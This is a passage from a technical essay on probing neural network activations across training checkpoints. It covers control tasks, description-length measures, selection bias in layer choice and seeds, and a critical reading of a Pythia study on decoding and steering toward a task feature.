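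The researcher has to refit the control at every checkpoint, because accuracy on random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a network with random weights. Selectivity, the real score minus the random-label score, can also create a false fade if the real score holds steady while random labels become easier to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues more generally that control tasks are unlike any real linguistic task, because the best model for them is a pure memoriser. Publishing both scores means readers don't have to rely on the difference alone.

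### Description length

Accuracy doesn't show how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks and trains a new probe on everything sent so far before each block. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

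L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block),

where pᵢ is the probability that the i-th probe gives to the correct labels. A feature that a probe can learn from few examples produces a short code.

Suppose 800 yes/no labels are encoded in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block always takes 100 bits. At one checkpoint, the remaining blocks take 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 230 bits. At a later checkpoint, they take 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 bits per label, for a total of 350 bits. The final probes do equally well at both checkpoints, but the feature has become harder for a probe to learn, which accuracy alone would miss.

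Description length also guards against false fades caused by a probe's random starting weights. When Voita and Titov changed only the random seed, accuracy on ELMo's first layer moved from 97.48% to 97.38%, and on the second from 97.31% to 97.48%. If these changes appeared between two checkpoints, the first layer's drop would look like slight fading, and the two changes together would look like migration. Code lengths clearly separated the layers, at 96 and 115 kilobits. A longer code shows that a feature has become harder to read, but not whether it has shrunk, spread out or been partly lost.

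### Layer choice, fixed inputs and training seeds

The highest of many noisy scores tends to overestimate the true score. If a feature's true score is 0.70 at each of 20 checkpoints and every measurement has an independent error with standard deviation 0.03, the highest measured score will average about 0.756. The curve will then seem to fall by about 0.056 on average from its peak to its last point. Choosing the peak checkpoint on one set of data and scoring it on another removes this bias, and the same applies to choosing a layer.

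Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, found that choosing the layer on the test data raised the peak score by 0.034 on average in networks for brain recordings. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the output only because of this choice. The bias was smaller in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), between 0.001 and 0.019 for probes at twelve layers. Jiang notes that when several layers reach a perfect score, the "best" one depends on how the software breaks ties. The "best" layer can therefore change between checkpoints for that reason alone.

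Changing the inputs can also make a feature seem to fade when it hasn't, as in Garg's synthetic studies. If a researcher tested each checkpoint on its own games and stronger play produced more even positions, the material score would vary less and could seem to fade. For example, r² would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 if the score's variance fell from 5 to 2 while the probe's average squared error stayed at 1. Testing every checkpoint on the same games prevents this.

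Retraining the network from different random starts shows whether a fall comes from the training method or from one unlucky run. Van der Wal and colleagues had ten runs for each Pythia size. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance, while the other eight were stable. A researcher who studied only one of those two could mistake an unstable run for ordinary late fading. But accuracy on multiple-choice tasks fell late in training in all four smaller sizes, so that decline is not an accident of one run. Refitting a probe five times on one network is no substitute for retraining, because it varies only the probe.

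### The binding study

Ravulapalli and Chadha's study of Pythia shows how hard it is to test whether a network uses a feature at each stage of training. The widening gap between the best layer's probe and the final layer's is not enough to conclude that the network represents which task the prompt assigned and loses that information before the output.

Ravulapalli and Chadha explain why this doesn't follow. Let Z be the correct task, R the final hidden state, and S the scores that the network gives to the candidate tasks. The network computes S from R, so R already contains everything in S. The information about Z that R holds beyond S is therefore

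I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R),

where H(Z | S) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, that remains for someone who knows S. Comparing a probe with the network's answer doesn't measure this quantity, because the answer is only the highest of the scores.

In one counterexample, Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, R = Z, and the scores are S = (0, Z − 2). The scores are (0, −2) when Z is 0 and (0, −1) when Z is 1, so the network always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. The second score determines Z exactly, so the entropy of Z is zero given either R or S, and the readout loses no information about Z. Yet a probe on R gives the right answer every time the network is wrong, which looks like hidden knowledge.

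A test on real checkpoints compared a decoder fitted to the final state with one fitted to the scores. At step 143,000 the two performed almost equally on the 193 trials that the network got wrong, with a difference in log loss of −0.007 (95% interval −0.179 to 0.162). At step 1,000 the log loss of the score decoder was lower by 1.811. An ideal decoder of the state could never do worse than one of the scores, so the early result must come from a poor fit. The decoders had only 20 training examples per task, so the near tie at step 143,000 is also weak evidence that the readout loses no information.

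The steering experiment covers three checkpoints at two model sizes. For each wrong answer, the researchers pushed the activations away from the network's answer and towards a target, by half the length of the activation vector. The target was either the true task or the one the probe had decoded. As a control, they used a random push of the same length. The table gives the number of answers that became correct.

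| Model | Step | Wrong answers | True target | Probe's target | Random push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| | 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| | 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| | 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, steering with the probe's target worked on 19% of wrong answers at step 8,000 and 64% at step 143,000. With the true target, it rose only from 80% to 89%. The network could already respond to the feature at step 8,000, so most of the later gain probably came from a better probe.

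The counts support this reading. When the probe is right, pushing toward its target is the same as pushing toward the true target, so any difference in repairs must come from trials where the probe was wrong. At step 8,000 the difference was 183 of 298 failures, so the probe was wrong on at least 61% of them. At step 143,000 pushing toward the probe's target repaired 64% of failures, while random pushes repaired only 8%, which is hard to explain unless the probe was usually right.

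The effect of steering with a probe's target therefore depends on both the quality of the probe and the network's sensitivity to the feature. A test of whether the network uses the feature should steer towards the true value at the same layer at every checkpoint, whereas this study's layers differed between checkpoints. It should also count the correct answers that steering makes wrong. On all 400 trials at step 8,000, steering with the probe's target lowered accuracy from 0.255 to 0.238, even though it corrected some wrong answers. If these are the same trials as in the table, it made about 63 of the 102 originally correct answers wrong. At the end of training, steering with the probe's target raised accuracy from 0.323 to 0.753.

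Even steering towards the true target shows only that later layers can respond to the intervention, not that they normally use the feature. Testing whether they do would require ablating the feature at each checkpoint and refitting a probe to confirm that it is gone.

The evidence is also limited because the decoder comparison covers one training run and one held-out prompt template. The released material lacks the files behind the steering counts and the code that produced the study's results for a second model family, OLMo-2. The study is a preprint and lists no peer-reviewed venue. In a second implementation, which shares no analysis code with the first, the task did become easier to decode as Pythia-1.4B trained.

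The study's tests on changing states also show how much its model differs from a board network. In a task about objects that move between boxes, probes read the initial contents with accuracies of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current contents with only 0.00 to 0.29. The probes mostly found what the prompt had stated, so a world-state study needs to test values that change after the text first gives them.
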